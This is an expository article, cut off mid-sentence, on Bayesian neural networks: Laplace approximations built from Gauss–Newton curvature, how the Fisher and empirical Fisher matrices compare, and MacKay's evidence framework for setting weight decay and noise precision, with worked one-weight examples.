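# Bayesian learning for neural networks with the Gauss–Newton approximation and the evidence framework

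## Training a network as inference about its weights

Bayesian learning for neural networks is a family of methods that treat a network's weights, its adjustable numbers, as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits a set of examples and discards all others, including many that fit nearly as well. Bayesian methods keep those other settings and count each in proportion to its probability. If the settings all give the same prediction for a new input, the examples determine the answer; otherwise, the spread of the predictions estimates how uncertain the answer remains.

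The oldest practical form of Bayesian learning for neural networks is also one of those that need the least computation. It places a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) around the weights found by ordinary training. The width of the Gaussian comes from the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the curvature of the loss that needs only first derivatives of the network. The evidence framework, which David MacKay brought to neural networks at the California Institute of Technology around 1991, then sets two constants otherwise tuned by trial and error: the strength of the penalty on large weights and the assumed noise in the data. Both ideas start from the fact that ordinary training is already a calculation with probabilities, though usually an implicit one.

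### The training objective as a probability

A feedforward network is a function $f(x;w)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output, with $k$ weights collected in the vector $w$. The training set $D$ holds $N$ inputs $x_n$, each with a target $y_n$, the value that someone recorded for it. When the task is to predict a number, training usually minimises a sum of two terms, which MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991), writes with a factor of one half in each:

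$$E_D(w)=\tfrac12\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(y_n-f(x_n;w)\bigr)^2,\qquad E_W(w)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i^2,$$

$$M(w)=\beta E_D(w)+\alpha E_W(w).$$

$E_D$ is the data error. $E_W$ measures the size of the weights, and adding it to the objective is the common remedy called weight decay: large weights let a network bend sharply to fit the accidents of its training set, so the objective makes them costly. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fix the exchange rate between the two. (Some later papers drop the halves, which moves factors of two into their formulas for $\alpha$ and $\beta$.)

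Now suppose that each target equals the network's output plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $1/\beta$. The probability density of one target is then proportional to $\exp\bigl(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}(y_n-f(x_n;w))^2\bigr)$. Independent probabilities multiply, so exponents add, and the whole training set has density

$$P(D\mid w,\beta)=\Bigl(\frac{\beta}{2\pi}\Bigr)^{N/2}\exp\bigl(-\beta E_D(w)\bigr).$$

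Viewed as a function of $w$, this is the likelihood. The weights that minimize the squared error also maximize the likelihood, and $\beta$ is the noise precision, the inverse of the noise variance.

Weight decay has the same reading. Before any data arrive, let each weight have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$. This is the prior,

$$P(w\mid\alpha)=\Bigl(\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}\Bigr)^{k/2}\exp\bigl(-\alpha E_W(w)\bigr),$$

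and $\alpha$ is the prior precision. Strong weight decay amounts to a firm prior belief that the weights lie near zero.

Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after the data have been seen:

$$P(w\mid D,\alpha,\beta)=\frac{P(D\mid w,\beta)\,P(w\mid\alpha)}{P(D\mid\alpha,\beta)}\;\propto\;\exp\bigl(-M(w)\bigr).$$

The denominator, the evidence, does not depend on $w$, so finding the best weights does not require it. The negative logarithm of the posterior is $M(w)$ plus a constant, so an optimiser that reaches a minimum of $M$ has found a peak of the posterior. The weights at that peak are the most probable weights, $w_{MP}$.

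So far, the probabilistic interpretation has only renamed existing quantities. MacKay acknowledged this in a later paper, *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, writing that the interpretation "adds little new at this stage". The position of the minimum depends only on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, so doubling both constants leaves $w_{MP}$ unchanged. But it changes the posterior from $\exp(-M)$ to $\exp(-2M)$, which is narrower. Tuning weight decay for accuracy therefore fixes the ratio but not the overall scale of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which is needed to estimate uncertainty.

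Treating training as inference also shows that squared error assumes Gaussian noise. Under that assumption a very large residual is almost impossible, so a few outliers can distort the whole fit. MacKay's paper describes his entry in a contest, run by the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers from December 1992 to April 1993, to predict a building's hourly energy use. The records contained glitches, some from cold water pipes that burst in a frost. MacKay had no noise model that allowed for outliers, so he removed the bad points by hand.

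Classification works in much the same way. The network outputs a probability for each class, and the data term is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. This is already a negative log likelihood, so there is no $\beta$ to set. Language models train on the same objective, with the next piece of text as the class.

### A network with one weight

A toy case makes the later arguments easy to check by hand. Let the network have a single weight and no input, with output $f(w)=w^2$. There is one target, $y=1.5$, and $\alpha=\beta=1$. The objective is

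$$M(w)=\tfrac12(1.5-w^2)^2+\tfrac12w^2.$$

The slope of the objective $M$ is $2w(w^2-1)$, which vanishes at $w=0$ and $w=\pm1$. The minima are at $w=\pm1$, where $M=0.125+0.5=0.625$, and there is a local maximum at $w=0$, where $M=1.125$. At either minimum the output is 1, which is below the target. Without weight decay, the minima would be at about $w=\pm1.22$ and the output would match the target exactly.

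The two minima are a simple case of a symmetry found in every network. If a hidden unit (an intermediate node) uses the tanh function, flipping the sign of its bias and of every weight into and out of it doesn't change the function the network computes. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change it either. MacKay's energy networks had between four and eight hidden units, and with eight there are $2^8\times8!$, or roughly ten million, copies of every peak. The copies don't harm prediction, since they all predict the same thing, but a single Gaussian can cover only one of them.

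The peaks in the toy case are also low, with a posterior density at $w=\pm1$ only $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ times the density at $w=0$. One noisy target gives little information about a weight, and a method that reports only $w=1$ does not show this uncertainty.

### Averaging over the weights

To predict the outcome $y$ at a new input $x$, the Bayesian recipe takes the prediction of every setting of the weights and averages them, each counting according to its posterior probability:

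$$P(y\mid x,D)=\int P(y\mid x,w)\,P(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

This is the predictive integral. Prediction with $w_{MP}$ alone amounts to pretending that the posterior is an infinitely thin spike.

With one weight, a computer can do the integral instantly. In the toy case, the average output is 0.89, somewhat below its value of 1 at the peaks, and the standard deviation of the output is 0.77. The integral averages the network's predictions, not its weight. The average weight is zero by symmetry, and a network with weight zero outputs zero, which is a poor summary of the predictions.

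Nobody can carry this out exactly for a real network. If $f$ were linear in the weights, $M$ would be quadratic, the posterior would be exactly Gaussian and the integrals would have closed-form solutions. That holds for the models in MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), which fit curves as weighted sums of fixed functions. It doesn't hold for a network with hidden units, because the output is not linear in the weights that feed them. Even the toy objective contains $w^4$. Evaluating the posterior on a grid is also impractical. With 100 points per weight, a grid needs 100 evaluations for one weight and $10^{20}$ for ten, and MacKay's networks had a few hundred weights.

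Titterington's *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks and Related Models* sorts the methods for dealing with an intractable posterior into Gaussian approximations, Markov chain Monte Carlo (a simulation that visits settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability) and variational methods, which choose the member of a simple family of distributions that lies closest to the posterior. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), describes Monte Carlo as the most faithful of these methods and the one that needs the most computation. It also reports that long Monte Carlo runs on modern networks often give substantially different results from the approximations that need less computation. Even with a tractable posterior, prediction requires an integral over the weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark by Samplawski,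 Kaur and colleagues (2026) of Bayesian methods for language models that also take images, approximates this integral by drawing ten settings of the weights and averaging the ten predictions.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the training data were too few to determine the weights (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome itself varies (aleatoric uncertainty). More data of the same kind would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

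In the toy case, the predicted variance of a second measurement would be the sum of about 0.60 from the unknown weight and 1 from the noise. With a hundred targets averaging 1.5 instead of the single one, the weight's contribution would fall to about 0.01, but the noise would still contribute 1.

John Denker and Yann LeCun drew this distinction before either term was common in the field. They point out in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* that even noise-free training data can leave the output uncertain if there are too few examples to determine the weights, and they attribute this to a lack of "data quantity, not quality".

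Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and its inputs. MacKay found, for example, that hot water use in a building depended strongly on the temperature and also on whether the day was a holiday. In a network whose only input is the temperature, the effect of holidays becomes part of the noise. If the network also has a holiday indicator as an input, the weights can fit this effect and more data can make the estimate of it more precise.

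Some errors fall under neither heading. The Computer Science department moved out of the building between that contest's training and test periods, which must have lowered the building's electricity use. A posterior over weights is conditional on the network, the inputs and the noise model, so it does not account for such a change.

### A short history

Stephen Gull and John Skilling developed the framework for image reconstruction in the late 1980s, before it was applied to neural networks, and MacKay credits them with it. In 1991 Denker and leCun, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, used a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a network that read handwritten digits to derive error bars for its outputs. They remarked in a footnote that the overall confidence factor in their formulas, $\beta$, was harder to measure than they would have liked. Buntine and Weigend, in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*,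 were working along similar lines, with penalty terms as priors and error bars on predictions. In *Bayesian Interpolation* and *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay added a way to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the training data, and an entry built on it won the energy contest by a wide margin. Radford Neal at Toronto instead sampled from the posterior by Monte Carlo, with no Gaussian assumption about its shape, first in a 1992 technical report and then in the book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996). The Foresee–Hagan algorithm of 1997 reduced the computation in MacKay's version enough for routine use on small networks, by taking the curvature from quantities that a standard optimiser already computes.

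Little happened for some years after that. The timeline in Gillis and Trappenberg has no new entry under Bayesian inference between 1995 and 2011. The Gaussian approach began to revive in 2018, when Ritter and colleagues applied a compressed form of the curvature, with one compact factorisation per layer, to networks far too large for MacKay's explicit matrices. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) connected such Gaussian posteriors to Gaussian-process regression, an older method that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. For the largest models, even the compressed curvature of all the weights takes too much computation. Since 2024, the usual compromise has been to freeze the language model, train a low-rank adapter (a small set of extra weights), and put the Gaussian over the adapter alone. Samplawski and colleagues compare that method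 with alternatives on models of up to 14 billion weights. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same compressed curvature to a fixed, already trained model without an adapter, and still cites MacKay's 1992 work as the origin of the method.

A system that may hand a case to a person needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. If it gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence, an example from Gillis and Trappenberg, nobody has a reason to step in.

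## A Gaussian posterior from Gauss–Newton curvature

The Laplace approximation replaces a network's intractable posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. It needs only an ordinarily trained network and a matrix of second derivatives. The usual choice for neural networks is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits one term of the exact matrix. Omitting this term saves computation, rules out negative variances, and is equivalent to replacing the network with a simpler one.

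### Expanding the objective around its minimum

Let $\Delta w=w-w_{MP}$ be the displacement from the most probable weights. A Taylor expansion of the training objective gives

$$M(w)=M(w_{MP})+\nabla M(w_{MP})^{\top}\Delta w+\tfrac12\,\Delta w^{\top}H\,\Delta w+\dots$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the $k\times k$ matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $w_{MP}$. The slope term vanishes because $w_{MP}$ is a minimum. Dropping the cubic and higher terms leaves a quadratic, and since the posterior is proportional to $\exp(-M)$, it becomes a Gaussian:

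$$P(w\mid D)\approx\sqrt{\frac{\det H}{(2\pi)^k}}\;\exp\bigl(-\tfrac12\,\Delta w^{\top}H\,\Delta w\bigr).$$

The Gaussian has mean $w_{MP}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *The Laplace approximation applied to Bayesian logistic regression* explain the inverse using a Gaussian in one dimension. Its negative log density is $(w-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, with second derivative $1/\sigma^2$, so a curvature of $H$ corresponds to a variance of $1/H$. If the objective rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, the Gaussian is narrow. With several weights, the off-diagonal entries of $H^{-1}$ are the covariances between weights, so the approximation can represent two weights that are each very uncertain even though the data determine their sum. The notes call the method "an incremental improvement of the MAP approximation", where MAP means using only the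 most probable weights.

For the earlier network with one weight, output $w^2$, target 1.5 and $\alpha=\beta=1$, the objective expands to $M(w)=1.125-w^2+\tfrac12w^4$, and its second derivative is $6w^2-2$. At the minimum $w=1$ the curvature is 4, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

### The part that Gauss–Newton keeps

For a real network, the second derivatives are the hard part. Write $e_n=y_n-f(x_n;w)$ for the residual of example $n$, and let the Jacobian $J$ be the $N\times k$ matrix whose $n$-th row holds the derivatives of the output $f(x_n;w)$ with respect to the weights. Differentiating the data error $E_D=\tfrac12\sum_n e_n^2$ twice gives

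$$\nabla^2E_D=J^{\top}J-\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_n\,\nabla^2f(x_n;w).$$

The term $J^{\top}J$ contains only first derivatives, which backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, already supplies. The sum over residuals contains the second derivatives of the network itself, a separate $k\times k$ matrix for every example. The Gauss–Newton approximation drops that sum. With the noise precision and the prior put back in, the precision matrix of the approximate posterior is

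$$A=\beta J^{\top}J+\alpha I,$$

and the posterior becomes a Gaussian with mean $w_{MP}$ and covariance $A^{-1}$.

In the one-weight network at $w=1$, the derivative of the output is 2, so $J^{\top}J=4$. The residual is 0.5 and the second derivative of $w^2$ is 2, so the term that Gauss–Newton drops is $-1$. With a prior precision of 1, the exact curvature of $M$ is $4-1+1=4$, while the Gauss–Newton value is $4+1=5$. The approximation therefore gives a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.25 from the exact Hessian.

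*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) discusses the two conditions that people usually cite for ignoring the dropped term. The term vanishes if every residual is zero or if the network is linear in its weights. But zero residuals on noisy data mean that the network has fitted the noise, and a network that is linear in its weights has no trainable hidden units. Piecewise linear hidden units, such as the ReLU, do not meet the second condition, because the output still contains products of weights from successive layers, and these products have non-zero second derivatives. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) proves a less restrictive result. If there is a limit on how sharply the outputs bend as the weights change, the total size of the residuals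 bounds the gap between the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix.

But the total size of the residuals overstates the problem, because residuals of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose the one-weight network has a hundred noisy targets averaging 1.5 instead of one target. The most probable weight moves to about 1.22, and individual targets may still lie one unit from the output. The second derivative of the output is 2 for every example, so only the sum of the residuals matters, and at the minimum that sum is 0.5 regardless of the number of targets. The dropped term is still $-1$, while the Gauss–Newton term grows to 598. The exact curvature of $M$ is 598, and the Gauss–Newton value is 599.

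In a real network the second derivatives differ between examples, so the cancellation is less exact. The residuals' contributions cancel to the extent that the residuals are noise unrelated to the second derivatives. If the network misses a pattern in the data, the residuals contain that pattern and their contributions may not cancel.

The approximate posterior can also be too narrow in one direction and too wide in another. If the toy network has two weights and the output $w_1w_2$, with the same target and constants, one minimum lies at $w_1=w_2\approx0.71$, where the output is 0.5. In the direction where both weights increase equally, the exact curvature is 1 and the Gauss–Newton value is 2, so the approximate posterior is too narrow. In the direction where one weight increases and the other decreases by the same amount, the exact curvature is 2 and the Gauss–Newton value is 1, so the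 approximate posterior is too wide.

### Why negative curvature is a problem

For any direction $v$ in the space of weights,

$$v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,v=\lVert Jv\rVert^2\ge0,$$

because the left-hand side is a sum of squares, one for each training example. Each square measures how fast that example's output changes when the weights move along $v$. Adding the prior gives $v^{\top}Av\ge\alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$, so $A$ always has an inverse, and the variance in any direction lies between zero and $1/\alpha$, the variance of the prior. A direction that changes no training output, to first order, keeps the prior variance exactly. If a network has more weights than there are training examples, at least $k-N$ independent directions are of this kind.

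The exact Hessian has no such guarantee away from a minimum. If the single target changes to 4 and the weight stays at 1, the residual becomes 3 and the exact curvature of the data error is $4-3\times2=-2$, while the Gauss–Newton curvature is still 4. Adding the prior precision raises the exact curvature only to $-1$. Its inverse would be a negative variance, which no distribution can have, and the supposed bell curve would rise without limit on both sides.

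The guarantee still matters after training. The exact Hessian cannot have negative curvature at a true minimum of $M$, but training often stops short of one. Immer (2020), in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*, points out that the Hessian at the weights an optimiser returns may not be positive definite, and may then have no usable inverse. For ReLU networks, the second derivatives do not exist everywhere, whereas the Gauss–Newton matrix requires only first derivatives of the network.

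The same sign matters in optimisation, where the matrix originated. Newton's method jumps to where the quadratic approximation has zero slope. In the example with target 4 and $w=1$, using the exact Hessian moves the weight to $-4$, while using the Gauss–Newton matrix moves it to 2, close to the true minimum at about 1.87. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, reports that several researchers found the Gauss–Newton matrix to work much better than the Hessian for training networks. He speculates that this may be because the network's own curvature can change sign over a short distance, so a quadratic model that relies on it is accurate only very close to the current weights. He also notes that different examples' contributions to the Gauss–Newton matrix cannot cancel each other, so a subset of the training data gives a steadier estimate of it than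 of the Hessian.

These are good reasons to prefer the matrix in an optimiser, but they apply only partly to a posterior. An optimiser can correct a slightly wrong step at the next iteration, but if the posterior covariance is too narrow, no later step in the calculation corrects it.

### Classification and the generalised matrix

A classifier outputs one score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_{n,c}$. With the negative log likelihood as the data error $E_D$, the Hessian splits in much the same way:

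$$\nabla^2E_D=\sum_nJ_n^{\top}\Lambda_nJ_n+\sum_n\sum_c\,(p_{n,c}-t_{n,c})\,\nabla^2f_c(x_n;w).$$

$J_n$ is now the Jacobian of all the scores for example $n$, and $t_{n,c}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. $\Lambda_n$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the scores, which for softmax equals $\mathrm{diag}(p_n)-p_np_n^{\top}$. The sum of $J_n^{\top}\Lambda_nJ_n$ over the examples is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which Nicol Schraudolph introduced in 2002. It cannot have negative curvature either, because the loss is convex in the scores.

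With two classes and a single score, $\Lambda_n$ reduces to $p_n(1-p_n)$, which is 0.25 for an example that the network classifies with probability 0.5 and about 0.01 at probability 0.99. One borderline example therefore narrows the posterior as much as 25 examples at 99%, if their Jacobians are equal. When the network classifies its whole training set with near certainty, the data add very little curvature at the posterior's peak, and the Gaussian widens towards the prior.

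Small residuals are also weaker evidence that the Gauss–Newton approximation is accurate in classification than in regression. When the model gives the correct class probability 0.99, the residual is 0.01, about the same size as $\Lambda_n$. As the fit improves, the term that Gauss–Newton drops shrinks, but so does the term it keeps. The relative error in the data curvature therefore need not go to zero, even though the absolute error does, by the bound from Kunstner and colleagues.

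The definition of the Gauss–Newton matrix is ambiguous because it depends on where the network stops and the loss begins. Kunstner and colleagues give an extreme case in which the whole network counts as part of the loss, so the "Gauss–Newton" matrix is the exact Hessian, including any negative curvature. Martens relays Schraudolph's advice to move as much as possible into the loss while keeping it convex. In practice, the softmax is then part of the loss and the network outputs the scores.

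### The Fisher matrix and its misleading relative

Many papers on Bayesian networks use the name "Fisher matrix" for their curvature. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. For a set of training inputs it is

$$F=\sum_n\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(y\mid x_n,w)}\Bigl[\nabla\log P(y\mid x_n,w)\;\nabla\log P(y\mid x_n,w)^{\top}\Bigr].$$

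The expectation in $F$ is over labels sampled from the network's own predictions, not the recorded labels. For squared error with a fixed noise level, and for softmax classification, $F$ equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. Kunstner and colleagues explain that in these models the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label, so averaging over the sampled labels leaves it unchanged.

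The Fisher matrix also gives a more general reason for the residuals to cancel. When labels are drawn from the network's own predictions, the residuals average to zero and the dropped term disappears. If the real labels follow nearly the same distribution, the term should nearly disappear for them too. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) states the corresponding result, that the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian as the model's distribution approaches the true one. The approximation is therefore good when the model describes the noise correctly, even if it doesn't fit every target exactly.

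The empirical Fisher matrix has the same formula with the recorded labels in place of the imaginary ones. It is easy to compute, because training already produces those gradients. Despite its name, it is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix from a sample, since the recorded labels do not come from the network's predictions. The one-weight network at $w=1$ shows how much this matters:

| Target | Residual | Exact data curvature | Gauss–Newton and Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
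|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 36 |

When the fit is perfect, the Gauss–Newton matrix is exact but the empirical Fisher matrix is zero, so a posterior built from the empirical Fisher matrix would be as wide as the prior. With a bad fit, that posterior would be far too narrow. These errors are most severe with a single example. Over many examples, the empirical Fisher matrix can come close to the true Fisher matrix if the squared residuals average out to the assumed noise variance and are unrelated to the gradients.

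Kunstner and colleagues argue that the conditions for this rarely hold in practice. Their example is linear regression, a very simple problem in which the Gauss–Newton matrix and the Hessian are identical. Steps based on the Fisher matrix adapt to the curvature, while steps based on the empirical Fisher matrix do worse than plain gradient descent. They do not dispute that optimisers using squared gradients often work well, and suggest that these optimisers may succeed by adapting to gradient noise. That explanation does not support using the empirical Fisher matrix as the precision of a posterior.

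This mistake is easy to make because the terms are used inconsistently. Statisticians often call the matrix $F$ above the "empirical Fisher" because it relies on a sample of inputs, while some machine-learning papers write "Fisher" when they mean the version computed from recorded labels. Kunstner and colleagues also found methods whose inventors used $F$ but which other programmers later implemented with recorded labels.

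### A change of model

The Gauss–Newton matrix has a second derivation, and it alters what the approximation means. Replace the network with its first-order expansion in the weights around $w_{MP}$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;w)=f(x;w_{MP})+j(x)^{\top}(w-w_{MP}),$$

where $j(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output at $w_{MP}$. This linearised network can still be a very bent function of the input $x$, but it is a straight line in the weights.

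When the Hessian of the data error is split in the same way for $f_{\text{lin}}$, the sum over residuals vanishes whatever the residuals are, because the second derivatives of $f_{\text{lin}}$ with respect to the weights are all zero. Its Jacobian is the same $J$ as the original network's at $w_{MP}$. The exact Hessian of its data error is therefore $J^{\top}J$, the Gauss–Newton matrix of the original network. The same argument works for classification, with $\Lambda_n$ between the two Jacobian factors.

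For squared error the result is stronger. The linearised objective is exactly quadratic, so the Taylor expansion has no higher terms to drop. It has the same value and slope as $M$ at $w_{MP}$, so its minimum is also there. The Gaussian with mean $w_{MP}$ and covariance $A^{-1}$ is then the exact posterior of the linearised network. The one-weight example confirms this in a line or two. At $w=1$ the linearised output is $2w-1$, and the objective

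$$\tfrac12(1.5-(2w-1))^2+\tfrac12w^2$$

has slope $5w-5$. Its minimum is at $w=1$ and its curvature is 5 everywhere.

So the variance of 0.20 is exact for a network with output $2w-1$. Unlike the original output $w^2$, this output can be negative, and the resulting posterior has only one peak, at $w=1$, whereas the original posterior has another at $w=-1$.

Khan and colleagues extended the result to other losses in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*. They construct a linear regression that uses the Jacobian as its input features, and prove that its exact posterior is the Laplace approximation with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. For classification the regression needs artificial targets. These are

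$$\tilde y_n=J_nw_{MP}+\Lambda_n^{-1}(t_n-p_n),$$

with noise covariance $\Lambda_n^{-1}$, and they stand in for the class labels. (The inverse exists for a single score with two classes. With a full set of softmax scores it needs care, because adding a constant to every score changes no probability.)

Immer separates the two steps that this result combines. Gauss–Newton turns the network into a model that is linear in its weights. The Laplace approximation then approximates that model's posterior with a Gaussian, though other inference methods could be used instead. For squared error, the Laplace step is exact, so linearisation is the only source of error. For classification, the Laplace step also introduces error, because the posterior of a linear classifier is not Gaussian.

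The separation is useful when training stops early. The posterior of the linearised network then peaks somewhere other than the current weights, and finding that peak is a convex problem. Immer and colleagues found that refining the posterior this way could improve results in small experiments, though it required more computation. They also conclude that predictions should average over the outputs of the linearised network, because the Gaussian is a posterior for that network's weights.

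For the network with output $w_1w_2$, Gauss–Newton gives a standard deviation of 1 at the minimum in the direction in which one weight grows and the other shrinks. Moving one standard deviation in that direction takes the weights from $(0.71,0.71)$ to $(1.41,0)$, which leaves the linearised output at 0.5 but reduces the original network's output to 0.

### How Gaussian is the posterior?

The Gaussian is exact for the linearised network. It can be a poor approximation to the original network's posterior if the peak it is fitted to is not Gaussian in shape, or if the posterior has other peaks.

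The true posterior of the one-weight network is asymmetric around its peak at $w=1$. Its density is 75% of the peak value at $w=0.5$ and 46% at $w=1.5$, whereas a Gaussian with variance 0.25 gives 61% at both points. Restricted to positive weights, the posterior has mean 0.83 and variance about 0.20. The Gauss–Newton variance matches this almost exactly, but only by luck, and the Gaussian's centre is still 0.17 too high.

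Immer and colleagues ran a similar check on a classifier with two parameters, a slope $w$ and an offset $b$. Its score is $5\tanh(wx+b)$, and the labels switch from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes zero. They drew $10^5$ samples from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method guided by the gradient of the objective. The samples formed a skewed cloud. The Laplace approximation peaked in the same place as the true posterior but was symmetric, so it extended into a region where the true posterior had almost no probability. Weights drawn from that region gave extremely wrong predictions when put into the original network. The skew is plausible from the formula, because making an already steep slope steeper hardly changes the fit, while reducing it to zero removes the boundary between the classes.

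The Gaussian approximation improves with more data, at least in a small model. For a fixed number of weights that the data can determine, the peak narrows as examples accumulate, so the Taylor expansion has to be accurate only over a shorter distance. In the one-weight network, at one standard deviation from the peak, the quadratic term is always 0.5, while the size of the cubic term falls from 0.25 with one target to about 0.02 with a hundred. The University of Edinburgh notes attribute this to the Bayesian central limit theorem, but caution that in high dimensions many directions may have only a few informative examples. MacKay similarly warned in 1992 that the Gaussian approximation in his own method becomes doubtful when there are few data per weight. Many modern networks have more weights than training examples, so the theorem does not directly guarantee that the approximation is accurate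 for them.

The other difficulty is that the posterior has many peaks. MacKay treated these as separate, one around each minimum of $M$, and fitted a Gaussian to each. Because of symmetries among the hidden units, many of the peaks are copies of one another, so describing one copy is enough, provided the peaks do not overlap.

With one noisy target, the one-weight network's posterior density at $w=0$ is still 61% of its peak, so the posterior is not split into separate islands of high density. The Gauss–Newton Gaussian falls to 8% of its peak at the same point. With a hundred targets, the posterior density at zero is less than $10^{-48}$ of its peak, and it becomes accurate to describe the posterior as separate islands.

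Other minima correspond to different functions, so two training runs can fit the data about equally well but make different predictions on a new input. This disagreement is epistemic uncertainty that a single Gaussian around one minimum leaves out. Capturing it requires more than one training run, or a method that does not start from a single posterior peak.

### What the other approximations represent

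Gaussian variational inference also ends with a Gaussian over the weights, but chooses it differently. It adjusts the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ until the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Gaussian $q$ to the posterior, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, is as small as possible. Immer, following Opper and Archambeau, sets out the conditions that the two methods satisfy:

$$\text{Laplace:}\quad\nabla M(\mu)=0,\qquad\Sigma^{-1}=\nabla^2M(\mu);$$

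$$\text{variational:}\quad\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla M(w)]=0,\qquad\Sigma^{-1}=\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla^2M(w)].$$

The Laplace approximation uses the slope and curvature at one point, while the variational method averages them over the whole Gaussian.

The difference is drastic in the one-weight network with one target, where only one Gaussian satisfies the variational conditions. It has mean 0 and variance 0.61, so it straddles both peaks of the true posterior density and has its own peak at a local minimum between them. With a hundred targets, the best variational Gaussian sits on one of the two peaks, and its variance is within 1% of the Laplace value. Immer regards the variational method as the more powerful of the two because it takes a wider region into account. But the variational method must estimate the averages during training, usually from random samples, while the Laplace approximation can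 start from a network that someone else has trained. Large networks also tend to require a further simplification. The common mean-field version treats all weights as independent, which discards the correlations that $A^{-1}$ would contain.

Monte Carlo sampling makes no assumption about the posterior's shape, and infinitely many sampled weight settings would reproduce the posterior exactly. Only sampling revealed the skew in the two-parameter classifier. In practice, the length of the run limits the method, because each new setting requires more passes through the training data and a simulation can spend a very long time in one region of high probability before it reaches another.

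Researchers cannot plot and inspect posterior samples for networks of realistic size, so they usually compare predictions instead. Gillis and Trappenberg report that long simulation runs disagree with approximations that need less computation, which is a reason to distrust a single Gaussian as an approximation to the full posterior. The disagreement does not show which problem is responsible, since it could come from skew within one peak, missing peaks, or a simulation that has not yet covered the posterior.

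Dropout sets a random selection of hidden units to zero at each training step, which discourages units from relying too heavily on one another. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time and uses the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. It represents a distribution of thinned-out networks around one set of weights. It needs no second derivatives and hardly any extra code. But the dropout rate largely determines the spread of this distribution, and at a fixed rate the randomness doesn't fade as data accumulate, whereas a posterior over well-determined weights would narrow.

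An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. In MacKay's picture, it places one point on each of several islands. It can therefore capture the disagreement between minima that a single Laplace approximation misses, but each member ignores the uncertainty around its own minimum. Every member requires a full training run. Putting a Gaussian around each member combines ensembles with the Laplace approximation and comes close to MacKay's original proposal of one Gaussian per island.

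## The evidence and the effective number of parameters

The Gaussian posterior has precision $A=\beta J^{\top}J+\alpha I$, so its width depends on the prior precision $\alpha$ and the noise precision $\beta$. The evidence framework estimates both by finding the values that make the training data most probable after averaging over the weights. The same calculation can be used to compare networks.

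The usual alternative to the evidence is to try several strengths of weight decay and compare the errors on held-out examples. MacKay lists four advantages of using the evidence instead. It needs no held-out examples, it allows the regularization constants to change while the network trains, it is not noisy, and it has a gradient, so a program can adjust many constants at once.

### Evidence for constants and for networks

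For a given network, the evidence for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is the denominator in Bayes' rule for the weights:

$$P(D\mid\alpha,\beta,\mathcal H)=\int P(D\mid w,\beta,\mathcal H)\,P(w\mid\alpha,\mathcal H)\,dw.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the model, meaning the network's architecture and the form of its prior and noise. The integral averages the probability of the recorded targets over weights drawn from the prior. If $\alpha$ is very small, most draws give wild functions that miss the targets, and if it is very large, nearly all draws give flat functions that also miss them.

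Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also unknown, integrating over them gives the evidence for the model itself:

$$P(D\mid\mathcal H)=\int P(D\mid\alpha,\beta,\mathcal H)\,P(\alpha,\beta\mid\mathcal H)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

The evidence can be used to rank a network with four hidden units against one with eight, or against a model that is not a network. Multiplying a model's evidence by its prior probability gives its posterior probability, up to a constant factor. MacKay usually gives the candidates equal prior probabilities and ranks them by evidence alone.

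That shortcut can fail, as MacKay shows with an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The "Sure Thing" hypothesis is that the data had to be exactly what they were, so its evidence is very high. But a similar hypothesis exists for every data set that might have occurred, so each should have a correspondingly tiny prior probability.

### The Occam factor for one weight

Suppose that a model has one weight and that its posterior has a single sharp peak. The area under the peak is roughly its height times its width, so

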